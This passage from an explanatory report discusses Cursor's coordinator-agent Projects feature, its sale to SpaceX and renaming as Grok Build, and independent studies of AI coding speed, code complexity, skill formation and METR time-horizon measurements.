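In Projects, the user chats with a coordinator agent, which writes no code itself and sends other agents to do the work. This is close to the chatbot standing in for an engineering department that Truell contrasted in 2024 with being in the driver's seat. Robbins and Lindh call Projects "the concrete implementation" of the vision in Truell's February post.

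Unlike a plain chat box, the coordinator makes a plan, and the agents keep shared files about the codebase and the user's preferences, so people don't have to explain everything again. Users can also inspect as much of the work as they like. In a migration, the engineer first agrees on a safe approach with the coordinator and reviews each pull request closely, then reviews fewer as the changes prove sound. This is a sensible way to delegate several hundred similar changes.

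It is less reassuring about the "tiny micro decisions" that Truell gave as his reason for keeping people in control. An engineer who spent an eight-hour day reviewing 100 pull requests would have less than five minutes for each. No one could read everything that larger groups of agents produce. Lin reports that the system behind the SQLite experiment peaks at around 1,000 commits, or saved sets of changes, per second. He also describes a failure he calls "split-brain design", in which two planner agents, unaware of each other, build the same concept in different ways. In the shop's software, one might count refund days in the customer's local time and the other in UTC. Better coordination could make the agents use the same rule, but the shop's owner still wouldn't have chosen it.

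Early in 2026 a group of Cursor's agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code, which were hard to assess at first. Willison noted that outsiders were sceptical, especially once they saw that the project's automated checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. Cursor appeared to fix those problems within days. Lin later called the browser a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software".

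Whether the driver's seat survives depends on what Truell meant by it. A person directing a fleet of agents chooses the goal, can interrupt at any time and decides whether to accept the result. But the agents now make many of the choices in between, unless somebody thinks to ask about them. By December 2026, Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, described verification as the biggest bottleneck in software development with AI. A shorter account of the logic would help with verification, so it is a little surprising that Cursor has put so much more effort into producing code than into making it readable.

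### Competition and the sale to SpaceX

Competition probably explains part of this. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that people can use without Cursor's editor, and The Decoder saw Cursor 3 as following the same trend. Both companies also supplied Cursor with models. The index Amplifying reports that Cursor at one point accounted for an estimated 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor responded by developing its own Composer models, starting from open models by the Chinese company Moonshot. Under that pressure, spending years on a new notation that no customer had asked for would have been much riskier than building better agents.

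Truell also had a commercial interest in promoting agents, because an agent that works for hours uses far more computing than an autocomplete suggestion, and a company that charges for usage gains when customers run many agents. That is a reason to be careful with figures in posts promoting the product, especially when they count accepted work and leave out failures. It doesn't make his forecasts wrong, and customers evidently wanted much of what Cursor was offering. According to Amplifying, its annual revenue roughly doubled from $2 billion in February 2026 to $4 billion in June.

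The sale to SpaceX can't easily explain the February post, because the two companies announced their partnership only in April. That deal gave Cursor computing power to train its models and gave SpaceX an option to buy the company. On June 16 SpaceX signed a binding agreement to pay the $60 billion entirely in its own shares (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). Truell said he was "excited to join forces" and that the companies had "lots to do together" (Combs, 2026, *Cursor CEO 'excited to join forces' with SpaceX*). Payment in shares gave Cursor's owners an interest in SpaceX's success as well as their own product's.

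On the day the purchase closed in August, Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. On November 30, SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build and combined it with its own terminal tool, which was already called Grok Build. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that many developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between AI models. The renamed product still offers models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models on November 12 but postponed this without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Faisal, however, writes that OpenAI has already cut off access.

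Truell's position since the sale is less clear. He was chief executive when SpaceX signed the agreement in June, but Cursor did not mention him or name a leader when it announced the completed purchase. His colleagues wrote the posts on agent swarms, Projects and the Agent SDK that set out the company's plans in the second half of 2026. Those posts followed the direction of his February post, and none of the three products was the higher-level notation he had wanted a year earlier.

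## What independent studies show about programmers using AI

Outside researchers have gathered evidence on three of Truell's forecasts: that carefulness will matter a little less for programmers, that their work will move towards deciding what to build, and that AI will take decades to transform the world. Much of this evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, when the tools were considerably weaker than today's agents.

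### Speed and complexity after adopting Cursor

If carefulness is going to matter less, projects should be able to produce code faster with AI without making it worse. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this happened in open-source projects on GitHub.

They found 806 projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and used the date of that file as the date of adoption. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, then compared how much each group changed. If, for example, complexity rose by 50 percent among adopters and by 10 percent in the matched projects over the same months, they would attribute roughly the difference to Cursor. This assumes that without Cursor the two groups would have continued to develop in parallel, as they had before adoption.

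In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 29 percent on average, and the number of commits did not change significantly. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 percent. Complexity, a score for how hard code is to understand, rose by 42 percent. Both increases lasted. (The authors' discussion also gives 25 percent for complexity, but their main estimate works out at 42.)

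Adopting Cursor had no significant effect on the warnings once He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each codebase. Adopters wrote more code, and more code contains more problems. But after the same adjustment, complexity was still 9 percent higher than in comparable projects, so Cursor probably made the code more complicated.

More complex code slows later work, but the researchers estimate from their model that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the speed gained from Cursor. They suspect that many developers got frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor files, the gain in speed persisted and the decline in quality was larger. So developers who kept using the tool seem to have worked faster and produced messier code, which gave them more to check.

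Most of these projects were small. Half of the adopters had three contributors or fewer, whereas Truell is mainly concerned with professionals who share a large codebase. Volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like, and companies often have reviewers who would catch some of the problems. The researchers also couldn't see how much anyone used Cursor, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools.

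The complexity score also rests on the assumption that a person has to understand the code. Truell himself said that on a large shared codebase "you still have to look at the code". If agents come to do all the later editing, code that people find hard to follow may be less of a problem, provided the agents can follow it.

Evidence on how AI-written code fares in review is mixed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems, citing code quality and the projects' conventions. But in a study cited by He and colleagues, 83.8 percent of 567 pull requests from Claude Code were accepted and merged. Selection may explain part of the gap, because developers who send AI-written code to a real project have probably checked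 it after generating it and may have thrown away worse attempts.

### How much faster programmers work

The best-known experiment on speed is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks. Hackaday (2025) reported that using tools like Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet made the developers about 19 percent less productive. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*.

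Those models are far behind current ones, so the slowdown is a poor guide to working with AI today. The gap between what programmers believed and what was measured is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. Truell gave Newton an estimate of this kind in August 2025, when he agreed that in some companies work that used to take eight hours now took five or six.

A newer experiment shows how quickly such results go out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making the same AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had AI, so the pilot can't show how long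 the work would have taken without it. It also covered only one task, with an easily measured result.

### Who gains from agents

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies using Cursor merged 39 percent more pull requests once they had its agent, according to a Plushcap summary of Cursor's post. This measure has the same weakness as Cursor's own counts of pull requests, and the data come from Cursor's customers. But *University of Chicago Study Reveals AI Agents Boost Developer Output by 39%* also reports that companies did not have to reverse many more merges or fix many more bugs afterwards.

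That is a better result for quality than He and colleagues found. Both results can be true, because reversals and bug fixes reflect only the faults that somebody has noticed, while complexity can build up long before it causes trouble. Companies may also review code more thoroughly than small open-source projects do.

Sarkar found that more experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. The acceptance rate was 6 percent higher for each standard deviation of extra experience, which is roughly the gap between an average developer and one in the top sixth. Experienced developers may be better at giving instructions, choosing suitable tasks or recognising good code. The acceptance rate alone can't show which explanation is right, or whether the code was correct.

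Experienced developers also tended to plan more before coding. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that users asked the agent to write code in nearly two-thirds of first messages. Other first messages were requests to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan, and these were more common among experienced developers. LeadDev quotes Sarkar as suggesting that agents may shift work from "the syntactic activity of typing code" to a "semantic activity" of instructing.

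This is fairly close to what Truell meant by logic design, but someone can instruct an agent without deciding what to build. A plan for the online shop, for example, might list which files to change and leave the refund rule as it was. Someone who asks an agent to interpret code is also still trying to understand code. And the finding compares more experienced people with less experienced ones. Senior engineers presumably planned more before agents existed, so the comparison doesn't establish that agents caused anyone to plan more.

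Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period in which much better models came out. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi writes for Cursor that better AI led to greater demand for AI. Greater demand would fit Truell's forecast if people were using the time they saved to attempt harder things, or if they were handing over more of the same work.

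### Learning to judge software

Today's experienced developers learned by writing code themselves. If their judgement depends on that experience, newcomers who leave the code to agents may never develop the same judgement, which would be a problem for the future Truell describes.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People chose whether to ask, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between those who asked and those who didn't. The paper associates the weaker results with help that replaces a person's own reasoning.

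*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests where nobody enforces limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that the authors link to AI was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the contestant lists of two elite competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among newcomers who reached the collegiate contest, those who had moved further towards that style performed better without AI. The authors' explanation is that the competitions select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

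*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that people in learning experiments repeatedly do better work while they have AI, but their ability afterwards is unchanged or reduced. The results depend largely on how people interact with the AI. The paper adds that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

Puzzles and contests test whether people can solve problems unaided, whereas a logic designer would mostly have to judge solutions that AI produced. The shop's owner can judge whether 14 days is a fair refund period without knowing any Python. But to ask which time zone the program uses to count those days, the owner has to know that programs can get this wrong, and people usually learn that by writing software or running into the problem themselves. So newcomers will probably need some practice with code even if their jobs no longer require them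 to write it.

### Can AI choose what to build?

Truell expected taste to stay with people. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is relevant because it covers tasks with no answer key. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

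Designing an evaluation is similar to deciding what software to build, because the hard part is knowing what would be worth having. But a poor result could mean either that the models lacked good ideas or that they didn't know what METR needed, and the second problem is easier to fix, because METR can tell them. The models are also improving. METR rated the newer model Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

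The strongest models still fall short on ordinary office work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This supports keeping people in charge for now, but it is weaker support for Truell's view that taste will stay human, because a model could fail at a task for many reasons other than taste.

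### "Decades", and the obstacles Truell named

Near the end of the August 2025 interview, Newton asked whether AI was about to change everything or was at the start of a process lasting decades. Truell said he thought it would take decades, though AI would still transform the world. He was talking about AI in general, and in his bull case programming changes much faster, so rapid change in programming would not prove him wrong.

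He named three technical obstacles to handing over all of programming:

- **Learning on the job.** A model has to understand a whole codebase and the organisation around it, and learn from its mistakes. Developers can give it more text to read at once or train it again on new data, but Truell thought both had big problems.
- **Using software as a person does.** Programmers click through what they have built and rely on other visual tools, such as dashboards that show how a program is performing.
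- **Staying coherent.** Models could then work for minutes or sometimes hours, and he wanted them to handle tasks that would take a person weeks.

Truell thought the field produced an important new idea about once every three years, and that continual learning might need one. Newton replied that METR kept finding that models could do longer tasks. Truell agreed that progress was real but pointed to self-driving cars, which people in 2017 had expected within a year.

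METR's measure is the 50 percent time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In simplified form, the curve is:

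```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR needed harder tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). If the trend continued, the horizon would reach two 40-hour working weeks in about May 2027 and four in about August. That would meet Truell's condition of tasks worth weeks of human time within about two years of his naming it, at least for tasks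 like METR's.

### What a time horizon leaves out

METR (2026) explained in January that a model's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50 percent success rate. The model is usually much faster than a human, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for 27 hours. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

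The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This matters for the newest results because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

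Work inside companies looks much harder for AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, Naam found that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine hours and six hours. METR did not measure those figures directly; Naam derived them from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability. Even if they are a few times too high, most of the gap would remain. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

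Truell's first obstacle, learning on the job, could explain part of this. An employee's task often depends on things that colleagues know but nobody wrote down, and a model's success on separate tasks doesn't show that it can learn these things and remember them next month. Cursor's Projects feature partly compensates by keeping shared notes for its agents, but they have to reread the notes each time. Agents have also become better at using software, and Cursor's cloud agents can now return demos of what they built, though time horizons don't measure that skill separately. Of the three obstacles, Truell's caution still looks most justified for learning on the job.
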